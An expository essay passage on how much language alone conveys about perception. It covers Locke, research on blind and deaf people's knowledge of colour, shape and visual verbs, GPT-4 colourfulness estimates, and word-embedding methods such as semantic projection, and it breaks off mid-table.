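# What Text Alone Can and Cannot Teach About the Physical World

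## What does it mean to learn about the world from words alone?

Philosophers have long asked how much a learner can find out about the physical world from language alone, and language models now allow the question to be studied experimentally. A common starting point is a person blind from birth who learns from others that marigolds are yellow. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) traces the example to the English philosopher John Locke. In the example, the person could go on describing marigolds as "yellow" while believing that yellow is the name of their texture. The person accepts a true sentence but still lacks some understanding of it, and the question is what that understanding consists of and whether more words could supply it.

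In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), Locke describes a blind man who studies books to learn what scarlet is. The man announces that he knows what the word signifies, and when a friend asks, he answers that scarlet is like the sound of a trumpet. Locke's explanation is that a definition joins several ideas together, so it can build a complex idea out of simple ones the hearer already has, but it cannot give the hearer a new simple idea. Words can therefore explain a statue to a blind man, who knows shape by touch, but they cannot explain a picture. Someone who has seen all the colours could understand "rainbow" from a description without having seen one, but no description can convey the taste of pineapple to someone who has never tasted it.

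Locke's blind man lacks only the simple ideas that come through sight alone. A system trained only on text has no simple ideas at all, so on Locke's theory it should fail everywhere, with the shape of a statue as much as with the color scarlet. Locke could not test this because he had no learner who, like a text-only language model, had to learn everything from words. He remarked that the scholars' definition of motion seems less useless than their definition of light only because people can feel motion as well as see it, so no one has to learn it from a definition alone.

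### Four learners

People born blind do not learn about the world from words alone, though the debate often treats them as a natural experiment in learning from text. They have at most faint light perception and no visual memories, but they have touch, hearing, a moving body, and other people who answer their questions. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) points out that things that glimmer are usually smooth and that staring takes muscular effort, so a blind person can connect even these visual verbs to their own sensations. Blind people also learn from far less language than a large language model does. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a person has taken in somewhere between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a model's training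 text contains.

A word-embedding model has no senses and learns only from text. It is based on distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. *Words and Worlds Both* (2025) gives an example in which "apple" and "sweet" become related because they often occur together, while "apple" and "peach" become related because both occur with "sweet", "juicy" and "round". The model gives every word a list of numbers, called its embedding, and training adjusts the lists until words used in similar contexts have similar ones. In one such model, the nouns closest to "tasty" included *bruschetta*, *tiramisu* and *taramasalata*. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023) explains that a reader who has never eaten taramasalata can infer from this that it is probably quite good. This is possible because the word statistics reflect the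 experience of people who have eaten it.

A text-only language model is also trained only on writing, but on a different task. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually follows would have been slightly more probable, and repeats this step across an enormous body of text. A model can better predict the end of a sentence about a glass falling on tiles if it has picked up something about what happens to glass when it hits tiles. However, training rewards the likely continuation, which is not always the true one. A language model also represents a word differently in each sentence, whereas a basic embedding model has a single list of numbers for "bat" whether the text is about the animal or the club.

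A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Xie and Alanwar explain that most such systems convert images into the same kind of units as text and pass them to a language model. When such a model gives the right colour for marigolds, it may have learned this from photographs, captions or ordinary prose, and the answer alone does not show which. Most leading models of late 2026 are vision-language models, so they are poor evidence of what text alone can teach.

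### What there is to know about a marigold

The least a learner can get from words is a stated fact, such as "marigolds are yellow", which can be learned from a single sentence and repeated. Knowing relations of similarity and order goes further. The *Consensus Paper* (2023), a joint statement by researchers on abstract concepts, observes that many people born blind know that red is closer to orange than to green. A learner can get such relations right without knowing any exact values. Knowing a quantity means knowing the value itself, such as how tall a giraffe is or how much heavier a cup becomes when someone fills it. Everyday words convey such values only coarsely, since a cherry and a raspberry are both "red" and, as Kim and colleagues note, lions and elephants are both "large".

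Practical skill is a separate kind of knowledge, because a person can describe perfectly how to ride a bicycle without being able to ride one. Facts about the present are another kind. Earlier reading can't settle whether the banana on this table is ripe. Someone has to look at it or feel it, then put the result into words for a text-only learner to know it.

Another question is whether words can teach what an experience is like. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. But Mary is better placed than a language model because, as *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out, she already sees black, white and presumably shades of grey, through the same receptor cells in the eye that serve colour vision.

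Locke did not separate this last kind of knowledge from the others. He is most persuasive about sensation. A blind man who understood exactly what physically causes light would still lack the idea of light, just as knowing a blade's shape and motion does not give anyone the pain of a cut. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the blind man can know which things are red, what red resembles, or that only eyes detect it. Locke concluded that the man cannot know what the word "red" signifies, because he thought words signify ideas in the speaker's mind. A reader who rejects that theory of meaning can accept the point about sensation without accepting the conclusion. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), describes the modern form of the intuition as the belief that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact about marigolds and still miss any deeper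 understanding of colour. That belief is partly about relations and explanations, and experiments can test it.

### Do concepts need the senses?

Psychologists disagree about how far human concepts depend on perception, and their theories suggest different prospects for a learner that has none.

Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, argues that thinking uses the same brain systems as perceiving. When a person hears a cat purr, sensory areas of the brain respond. Attention selects one component of that response, the purr, and memory stores it. The brain can later recreate the purr by partly reactivating those sensory areas. Memories of the same component combine into what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce any number of new simulations of purring, including purrs the person never heard. The resulting symbols are *modal*, since they belong to the perceptual systems, and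 their structure resembles the experience they came from. Psychologists call such theories embodied or grounded.

The opposing view became standard in cognitive science after the middle of the twentieth century. It holds that the mind translates perceptual states into *amodal* symbols, which are wholly different in kind from those states, and thinks by manipulating the symbols. They are roughly like the entries in a list that reads "chair: seat, back, legs". The link between symbol and percept is arbitrary, as it is with words. The words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", even though the color blue is closer to green than to red. Barsalou granted that amodal systems can handle abstract concepts and build new propositions out of old parts, as any theory of concepts must. But he objected that nobody had explained how the translation happens or how the symbols connect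 back to the world (the symbol grounding problem), and that amodal theories could accommodate almost any finding afterwards while predicting few in advance. He also cited evidence that damage to the visual system disrupts knowledge of categories that people know mainly by sight, such as birds.

Much of the later evidence is consistent with both views. In one well-known experiment, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then see a picture and decide whether the sentence mentioned the object in it. They respond faster when the eagle in the picture has its wings spread than when they are folded, which suggests that they had pictured the bird while reading. Ostarek and Bottini object that people would show the same advantage if they had stored "wings spread" only as an abstract symbol. They add that visual noise, which should disrupt any picturing, did not reliably reduce the advantage.

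Such noise does affect some other tasks. It made people worse at judging whether a table is round, but not at judging whether it is furniture. People born without hands understand and remember hand actions much as others do. Because they have seen hands all their lives, this shows only that simulating the *movement* is unnecessary. Ostarek and Bottini conclude from these results, and from work on colour knowledge in blind people, that sensory simulation is not strictly necessary for handling concepts, but that visual processes contribute when a task calls for visual information. Even this weaker claim sometimes fails. *Experiential traces first* (2024) reports five experiments on whether holding a location in mind affects how people process words associated with up or down. An effect appeared only when the task itself drew attention to vertical space.

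Results like these have supported hybrid theories, in which people learn from both word patterns and experience and combine the two. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Intra-Linguistic and Extra-Linguistic Data*, Andrews, Vigliocco and Vinson (2007) trained statistical models on language data, on data from outside language, or on both. In a review of this line of work, Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018) report that models represent concrete words better when features drawn from experience are added to those drawn from word patterns. The psychologist Max Louwerse gives language a larger role. *A test of the symbol interdependency hypothesis* sets out his view that language has come to encode relations in the world, including perceptual ones, so word patterns offer a fast, approximate shortcut that the perceptual system refines when a task requires it.

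If Barsalou is entirely right, a text-only system lacks the raw material of human concepts, even if it talks well. If Louwerse is right, it has the shortcut but nothing to refine it with, so it should do well on broad relations and worse on fine detail. But these theories are about people. If a text-only model ranks animals correctly by size, that shows the order can be recovered from text, but not whether people recover it that way.

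### Agreeing with people and being right

Comparing learners as different as a person and a list of numbers requires measures that do not depend on how either one stores its knowledge. The simplest is rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree on a scale from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Suppose the true order of size is mouse, cat, sheep, elephant, and a learner answers mouse, sheep, cat, elephant. Cat and sheep are each one place out, so the squared displacements add up to 2. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8, where 4 is the number of animals. A learner that took elephants to be only slightly larger than sheep could still score 1, because rank correlation measures only the order of the sizes.

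Representational similarity analysis applies the same idea to likeness by testing whether two systems treat the same pairs of items as alike. The table ranks the six possible pairs of four animals from most alike (1) to least alike (6). The first two columns of ranks are invented for illustration. The last column follows the evolutionary tree, with tied pairs sharing an average rank.

| Pair | People, judging by looks | Text-only learner | Common ancestry |
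|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin, shark | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| bat, crow | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| dolphin, bat | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| dolphin, crow | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| shark, crow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| shark, bat | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The learner's ranks correlate at 0.94 with the human ranks, which would look impressive in a published result, but at only 0.19 with ancestry. A learner that had the family tree exactly right would correlate at just 0.28 with the human judgments, so a researcher who used those judgments as the answer key would score it far below the first learner.

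The method also cannot detect a swap of sensations that leaves every similarity in place, because it compares only similarities. Locke's *Essay* describes such a swap between two men, where a violet gives one the sensation that a marigold gives the other, and vice versa. Both men would sort and name flowers without error, and neither could discover the difference.

The study by Kim and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to real judgments. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles. Each pair of animals scored 1 if they shared a pile and 0 otherwise, and averaging the scores within each group of participants gave a table of similarities. Sighted people's table correlated with evolutionary relatedness at 0.45 when they sorted by shape and at 0.03 when they sorted by colour. Their piles would be a poor guide to kinship, but they were not mistaken, because the task was to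 sort by shape or colour rather than descent.

The standard for a correct answer also varied from task to task. For size and height, Kim and colleagues compared each participant's order with the average order given by online workers. For skin texture, they could mostly rely on zoological facts, such as that birds have feathers and fish have scales. A learner with a low texture score is therefore wrong about animals, while one with a low height score differs from the online workers' average. The workers themselves gave an animal the same rank as that average only 66 per cent of the time.

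## What do people born blind know about how things look?

People born blind know a good deal about how things look, but much more about some features than others. The most detailed evidence comes from the animal study by Kim and colleagues, who tested 20 congenitally blind adults, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and 35 sighted people online. Blind participants read the animals' names on Braille cards, and sighted participants read them in print. Both groups sorted the same 30 animals by body outline, then skin texture, then colour or pattern.

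The average sortings by blind and sighted participants correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted participants consistently made a white pile (polar bear, sheep, swan), a pink pile (pig, flamingo) and several others. The blind participants' colour sortings contained no such groups, and blind participants agreed with one another hardly more than with sighted participants.

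### Remembered descriptions or inference?

Locke's blind man knows that marigolds are yellow because someone told him. If blind people generally learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking participants to label each pile they had made. They then scored how far sighted people's labels for each animal agreed:

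D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of words that participants gave for an animal, and n is the number of times they gave each different word. Suppose eight people call the polar bear "white" and two call it "pale". The score is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 0.64. It would be 1 if everyone had chosen "white", and 0 if no two people had chosen the same word.

| Sorting by | Blind group with sighted group | A sighted person with the other sighted people | A blind person with the sighted group | Ease of description (D) |
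|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The result is the opposite of what the remembered-description account predicts. Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words. The two groups agreed most about shape, for which sighted people's labels were long and varied and often fitted several piles at once ("four legs", "large").

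One weakness of this test is that a feature can be easy to describe and still seldom come up in conversation. Perhaps people don't talk much about the colours of animals. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility and knew of no evidence for it, but they did not measure how often people mention each feature.

They favour a different explanation, which they call inference from kind. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out much of what a robin looks like without hearing anyone describe one. This works well for shape and skin texture, which tend to depend on the kind of animal, but badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

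The blind participants' mistakes support this account. Their colour sortings correlated with evolutionary relatedness at 0.21, while sighted people's did not. When blind participants did not know an animal's colour, they seem to have relied partly on what sort of animal it was. In another task, participants heard three names and picked the animal whose shape differed most from the other two. For parrot, giraffe and ostrich, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, since the other two are tall and long-necked. Among blind participants, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

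Participants also said whether various animals have scales, feathers, skin or fur. For sharks, 55 per cent of blind participants chose scales, against 20 per cent of sighted participants, most of whom chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are so fine that they are hard to see. A person who reasons that sharks are fish and fish have scales gets the correct answer without looking. Similar reasoning presumably led half the blind participants to say that hippos have fur, and 45 per cent to say that rhinos do, since most land mammals have it. Nearly all the sighted participants knew that both have bare skin.

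Another possible explanation for the gap is Locke's point that blind people can learn shape by touch, but not colour. Kim and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. However, touch does not explain the furry hippos, since no participant had learned about hippo fur by touching a hippo. Published replies disputed whether patterns of word use could have taught blind people the same things.

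### A group can know what its members do not

The participants also ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height. The average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individual rankings differed much more. Sighted participants gave 81 per cent of the animals the same size rank as the online workers' average, while blind participants did so for 50 per cent. For height, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

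Averaging hides this because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one person ranks the cow two places too high and another ranks it two places too low, their average is correct even though both are wrong. The blind participants made the same broad distinctions as the sighted, ranking elephants and rhinos above bears and cows for size. But only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows, and giraffes to be taller than elephants.

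Blind participants also varied widely. For shape, texture, height and size, more than 30 per cent of them gave answers that Kim and colleagues could not distinguish from those of sighted people. So a person can acquire this knowledge without sight, although many do not. No blind participant reached that level for colour.

Some of the gap may come from knowing less about animals in general rather than about their appearance in particular. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar than the sighted participants did (2.58 versus 3.26 on a four-point scale). They also differed from the sighted when sorting animals by diet, though not by habitat. Kim and colleagues suspect that blind and sighted people agree more about things that matter in daily life, and hardly anyone in an industrial society needs to know how a rhino's skin differs from a bear's.

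### Why things have the colours they have

The animal study suggests that blind people know little about colour, but it tested only whether they knew which animal has which colour. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two other researchers asked what blind people understand about why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments with 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted adults.

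Participants first named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted participants. They then judged how likely it was that two objects of the same kind would share a colour, and the two groups gave similar answers. Both expected two strawberries to match, and also two stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose, but thought two books were less likely to match.

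As a control, participants also judged how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. The pattern reversed, and participants expected others to agree about what to do with a car but not about what to do with a leaf. So they saw natural things as more uniform in colour specifically, not in every way.

A second experiment used invented objects, so participants could not be remembering a description. They imagined exploring a remote island and finding things such as green gems called "Enly" that the islanders use for power. After hearing about one such object, they judged whether the next of its kind would have the same colour. Again they expected the colours to match for natural objects and for man-made objects whose colour has a function, and were less likely to expect this for ordinary man-made objects. With familiar objects, the gap between natural and ordinary man-made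 objects had been slightly smaller for blind participants than for sighted ones. That difference disappeared with the invented objects, which makes sense if sighted people had been relying partly on memories of real strawberries and cars.

In the last experiment, participants explained why objects have the colours they do, such as why a carrot is orange. For natural objects, about a third of each group replied that it just is that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis turning plants green. For objects whose colour has a function, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who wrongly believed that polar bears are black but gave a correct explanation of how that colour would help them, by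 absorbing heat and keeping them warm.

Psychologists call this kind of understanding an intuitive theory, meaning an everyday grasp of causes that lets a person predict things they have not observed. These results reverse the old intuition about marigolds. Bedny told the National Eye Institute that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. This is probably because people have to hear and remember an arbitrary fact separately for each object, while one explanation covers many objects.

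### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

An intuitive theory should also help with questions that people seldom discuss. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours 60 man-made objects have. The objects were in pairs with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but be irrelevant or distracting in the other. For example, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers.

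Hauptman and colleagues compared participants' estimates with those of a reference group of 40 sighted participants. The average correlation was 0.59 for blind people and 0.72 for the remaining sighted people. Blind and sighted people both assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by about the same margin. Another 20 sighted people rated how much having many colours would help each object's function. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind group's estimates and at 0.84 with the sighted group's.

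The participants' explanations differed more than the numbers did. One sighted participant said the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. This contrast supports the idea that sighted people draw partly on memory while blind people reason from what the maker wanted.

A stricter comparison uses the difference between the estimates for the two objects in each pair, so that their overall shape matters less. These differences correlated at 0.86 between the two sighted groups and at 0.51 between the blind and sighted groups.

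Hauptman and colleagues then put the same questions to a 2023 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that accepts only text. They describe it as trained only on text, although OpenAI has published too little about its training data for outsiders to check. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals, and it too gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. For the differences within pairs, its answers correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's but at only 0.23 with the sighted group's, which is too low to distinguish from no correlation.

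GPT-4's judgements of colourfulness may not be closer to blind people's than to sighted people's. With only 30 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for the correlation with blind people and from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 for that with sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness from language in partly different ways. Some of the model's answers were unlike those of either group. For example, it placed tape for scrapbooking 4.75 standard deviations above its average object, while both groups placed it close to their own averages.

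GPT-4 also explained its estimates, but the explanations are weak evidence of how it arrived at them. It wrote that most instruction manuals "I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text, though it has never seen a manual. A model trained on sighted people's writing can reproduce explanations like this whether or not it has anything like their reasons.

Blind people and GPT-4 also have different strengths. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, which are arbitrary facts that many blind people have not picked up. A system that has processed a vast amount of text can store such facts one by one. It might therefore match human estimates of colourfulness from memory, without understanding why makers use colour. Hauptman and colleagues do not settle whether it does. Newly invented objects, like those on the imaginary island,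 would test this better than fairy-tale books do, because no existing text describes them.

### Peeking, staring and sparkling

Besides colour words, the vocabulary of sight includes verbs such as "look" and "see". In the 1930s some educators called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms", because they believed the words meant nothing to the people using them. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman undermined this idea in 1985 with their study of Kelli, a blind four-year-old. When they told her to look, she held out her hands to examine something. When they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She understood that one can look without seeing, that colours belong to physical objects, and that only eyes can detect them. She also knew the colours of some familiar things, including milk, grass and her own golden dog.

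Kelli had adapted "look" to her own case but knew that it worked differently for her mother. Landau and Gleitman proposed that children learn part of the meaning of such verbs from the sentences the verbs appear in. English speakers say "look at a dog" but not "see at a dog", and "see that it is raining" but not "look that it is raining". A child can learn from these patterns that looking is an action directed at an object, while seeing can lead to knowing a fact.

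In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested how fine-grained such knowledge becomes in adults. They asked 25 congenitally blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. Each person rated 2,041 pairs, which took six to eight hours over several weeks. The researchers compared each group's average ratings with those of 266 other sighted people, tested online. For verbs of looking, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of shining, it was 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. Ratings also varied no more among blind people than among sighted people, unlike in the animal study.

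Both groups separated long, intense looking ("stare", "gawk") from brief looking ("peek", "glance"). They arranged the verbs of shining by how bright the light is and whether it is steady. "Flash" and "blaze" both describe bright light, but only a blaze is steady. Blind people agreed with one another about verbs of touch and sound slightly more than sighted people did, perhaps because they use those verbs more often.

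The participants could have produced their similarity ratings just by tracking which words occur together in other people's speech. Bedny and colleagues think this is unlikely because similarity ratings predict performance on other tasks, blind people use these verbs sensibly in conversation and in definitions, and blind and sighted people use the same brain regions when drawing conclusions from sentences about seeing. These are good reasons to think that blind people do more with the words than repeat a pattern, but they don't settle whether blind people learned the meanings from such patterns.

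Ratings of single words also miss much of what a person understands about sight. Bedny and colleagues give the example of Abigail, who glances at Leo's face across a room. A listener who understands vision can infer that Abigail may know Leo's mood and whether he is wearing a hat, but probably not the colour of his shoes. Nobody had yet compared blind and sighted people on such inferences.

The evidence on colour words is more mixed. In studies by Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018) and several earlier researchers, blind people judged how similar pairs of colours are. Bedny and colleagues report that the average judgments form a colour wheel, running from red through orange and yellow round to violet and back. Some blind individuals reproduced the wheel, but others differed widely from it. Saysani and colleagues also studied what people associate with colours. Campbell, Davis and colleagues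 (2025) report in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* that blind people's associations, such as blue with cold and red with hot, closely resemble those of sighted people. They add that later researchers could predict both groups' ratings from the contexts in which colour words occur.

Language seems to convey even odd associations to some extent. Sighted people tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering et al., 2018) found that people who became blind early in life do the same, but less strongly.

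Bedny and colleagues suggest that knowledge of verbs of looking is more uniform than knowledge of colours because people can infer more from the verbs. Someone who stared at a letter probably knows what it says, while someone who only peeked at it may not. Little follows from the fact that strawberries are red. Research by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) fits this suggestion. Blind people's judgments of how similar everyday objects are correlated at more than 0.88 with those of sighted people, but blind people were less likely to take colour into account, even when they could correctly say that bananas are yellow.

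### Differences that remain

Some differences between blind and sighted people appear only when researchers ask directly about the senses or use tasks that don't require answers in words. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), Speed, Poort and colleagues asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each of 100 things through sight, touch, hearing and other senses. Not all the blind participants were blind from birth, and one lost her sight as late as age five.

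Blind and sighted participants did not differ reliably in their average ratings for sight (4.09 and 4.36). Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 against 2.74) in every category except animals, probably because few people in either group have handled an alligator or a stork. Although the average ratings for sight were similar, the groups disagreed about particular words. Across the 100 words, their ratings correlated at 0.94 for smell and 0.93 for touch but only 0.55 for sight. Blind participants rated perfume as much less visual than sighted participants did, possibly because they know little about the design of the bottles, and rated satin and kerosene as more visual.

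In *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to express concepts through silent gestures. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to produce a gesture for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as likely to produce one for objects people use with their hands. They were also less likely to draw an outline in the air or to act out an animal with their own body. When the same people listed features in words, the two groups' answers were largely similar, with subtle differences that were greatest for animals. Tests that use only words may therefore overstate how similar blind and sighted people's knowledge is, at least their knowledge of spatial form.

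Blindness also affects which words children say first. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind toddlers with 72 sighted toddlers who had vocabularies of the same size, and accounted for the blind toddlers being older on average. The blind toddlers said some highly visual words, but they were less likely than the sighted toddlers to say words such as "blue" and "see". Blind children can evidently learn visual words through language, though not as easily as sighted children.

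### Deaf people and sound

Far less research exists on what deaf people know about sound, but its findings are similar. Campbell and colleagues found that deaf toddlers who use American Sign Language were less likely than hearing toddlers to produce signs about sound, such as the sign for "hear". They also describe an experiment in which native deaf signers felt sounds as vibrations. The signers managed to describe 95 per cent of the sounds, naming a possible source or a property such as loudness, or tracing the sound with the shape and movement of their hands. The experiment does not show what they had learned from language alone, because the vibrations gave them direct evidence.

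Speed and colleagues found that blind participants rated words about as highly for sight as sighted participants did. But they report that in a 2024 study by Amenta and others, deaf participants rated words as less connected with hearing than hearing participants did. This may be because sound is harder to learn about indirectly, or because the two studies worded the question differently. Amenta and colleagues asked how far "you" can experience something through each sense, while Speed and colleagues asked how far "people" do. A deaf person can know that people hear trumpets and still give a low rating to their own experience of hearing one.

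### A learner with no body

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that blind people have touch and hearing, which language models lack. This matters most for features that more than one sense can detect. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable" because people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them by touch. A blind person who infers that a stork has wings may have felt the wings of a toy bird or a roast chicken. A text-only learner can make the same inference, but everything it knows about wings comes from text. The correlation of 0.81 for shape therefore does not show how much text can teach about shape.

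Colour is a better comparison, because nothing a person can touch or hear resembles it. Even so, a blind person's other senses help. Bedny and colleagues describe how a blind woman might learn about glowing when a sighted companion remarks on a star. She can't hear or feel the star, so she can infer that sighted people detect glowing with their eyes and from a distance. A text-only learner perceives neither the star nor the companion, so it can't learn from noticing that it perceives one but not the other.

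The intuitive theories may depend on experience in the same way. The participant who said that colours attract children's attention had been a child, had wanted things and had presumably tried to get other people's attention. Text describes these experiences at length, but experiments on blind adults cannot show whether the descriptions alone would have been enough to form such theories.

Gaps in blind people's knowledge are an equally poor guide to what text can teach. Half of the blind participants did not call bananas yellow, but each of them had heard or read only a tiny fraction of the language used to train a large model. They also had little reason to remember a banana's colour, whereas a model is trained to predict the word "yellow" wherever it occurs.

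## How do facts about the world get into patterns of words?

Facts about the world get into patterns of words because what people write depends partly on what they have seen, heard and touched. People who write about ice often mention that it is cold, and sometimes that it has a blue tint. A learner that tracks these patterns can connect "blue" with "cold" through "ice", even if nobody writes that blue is a cold colour.

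Suppose someone counts how often four words appear near "ice", "sea", "fire" and "ember" in a collection of texts.

| | ice | sea | fire | ember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| red | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| cold | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| hot | 1 | 2 | 11 | 6 |

Each row is a very simple word embedding. Researchers often compare two embeddings by their cosine. They multiply the two rows column by column, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. For "blue" and "cold" this gives:

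(8 × 12 + 10 × 5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (√166 × √170) = 147 / 168 = 0.88

With counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0, when two words share no contexts, to 1, when they occur in the same contexts in the same proportions. "Blue" scores 0.88 with "cold" and 0.27 with "hot". "Red" scores 0.98 with "hot" and 0.17 with "cold".

This works even if "blue" and "cold" never appear in the same sentence. Words that appear together, as in "the water was blue and cold", have a first-order co-occurrence. The link in the table is a second-order co-occurrence, which connects words that appear with the same other words, whether or not they appear with each other. "Ice" contributes 96 of the 147 in the sum above, so it is the main link between "blue" and "cold".

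### Placing words on a scale

A cosine between two words measures only how related they are overall. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are, and a single similarity score can't express both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, use this example to introduce their solution. Semantic projection draws a line between two words with opposite meanings and finds where other words fall along it. In the invented example, subtracting the row for "cold" from the row for "hot" gives the line (−11, −3, 10, 6). The cosine of each colour with that line is then:

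blue: −102 / (√166 × √266) = −0.49

red: 118 / (√132 × √266) = 0.63

Negative scores lie towards the cold end and positive scores towards the hot end.

Grand and colleagues applied a close variant of this calculation to GloVe, a word-embedding model with 300 numbers for each word, learned from about 42 billion words of web text. They built each line from several pairs of opposites. For size, they averaged the nine lines that join "large", "big" and "huge" to "small", "little" and "tiny". They ran 52 tests, each pairing a category (such as animals, sports or cities) with a feature (such as size, danger or cost), and compared the projections with ratings from 25 people per test.

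The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.47. In the median test, the projection put 65 per cent of pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, because the average ratings from two halves of the group typically correlated at 0.94.

Results varied widely between tests. Sorting first names by gender produced a correlation of 0.94. The method recovered danger in every category where Grand and colleagues tested it, and size for animals and mythological creatures, but intelligence for only some categories. It failed to rank cities by cost (−0.15) or professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors (−0.12). Grand and colleagues suggest that people may describe some properties less consistently, or seldom write about them, but they leave the causes to later research.

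The embeddings contain some information about animals of middling size, not just extremes such as whales and mice, and the same holds for other kinds of items. Grand and colleagues tested this by removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 successful tests. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but people also agreed less about the remaining items, and the projections did not deteriorate reliably faster than human agreement did.

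The method needs both ends of the scale. When Grand and colleagues compared words with only one end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation dropped to 0.06. A word can be close to "big" for many reasons unrelated to size. Most of those reasons apply equally to "small", so subtracting "small" from "big" removes their effect.

The projection's success with mythological creatures can only come from what writers say or assume about them, since nobody has measured a dragon. Likewise, it ranks an elephant above a mouse because of how people write about them, so its rankings of real animals are accurate only to the extent that the writing is.

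### Deleting the evidence

Semantic projection also works for colours. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis had 12 congenitally blind and 20 sighted people rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) placed the same colours on the same scales using word embeddings. With embeddings learned from American fiction, a colour that scored one standard deviation higher on a scale received ratings 0.68 standard deviations higher from sighted people and 0.46 higher from blind people.

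Fiction predicted the ratings better than transcribed speech did, and better than a collection of web text about ten times as large. van Paridon and colleagues suspect this is because of idioms, since novels describe characters as green with jealousy or red with anger. But among 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the fiction-based projections. The students may already have shared so much culture that extra reading made no difference.

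In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan tested which sentences carry the associations by deleting different kinds of sentence from the fiction, training new embeddings on the rest, and checking how well these predicted the ratings. They chose one set of deletions by asking another 100 students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. At least two students agreed on each of 242 words, including "ice" for blue and cold. The paper also reports how much text each deletion removed.

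| Deleted sentences | Share of the text | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Those with both a colour word and an adjective from the scales | 1% | No meaningful change |
| Those with words closest in meaning to the colours and adjectives | 80% | Weaker |
| Those with the linking words students named | 31% | Much weaker |

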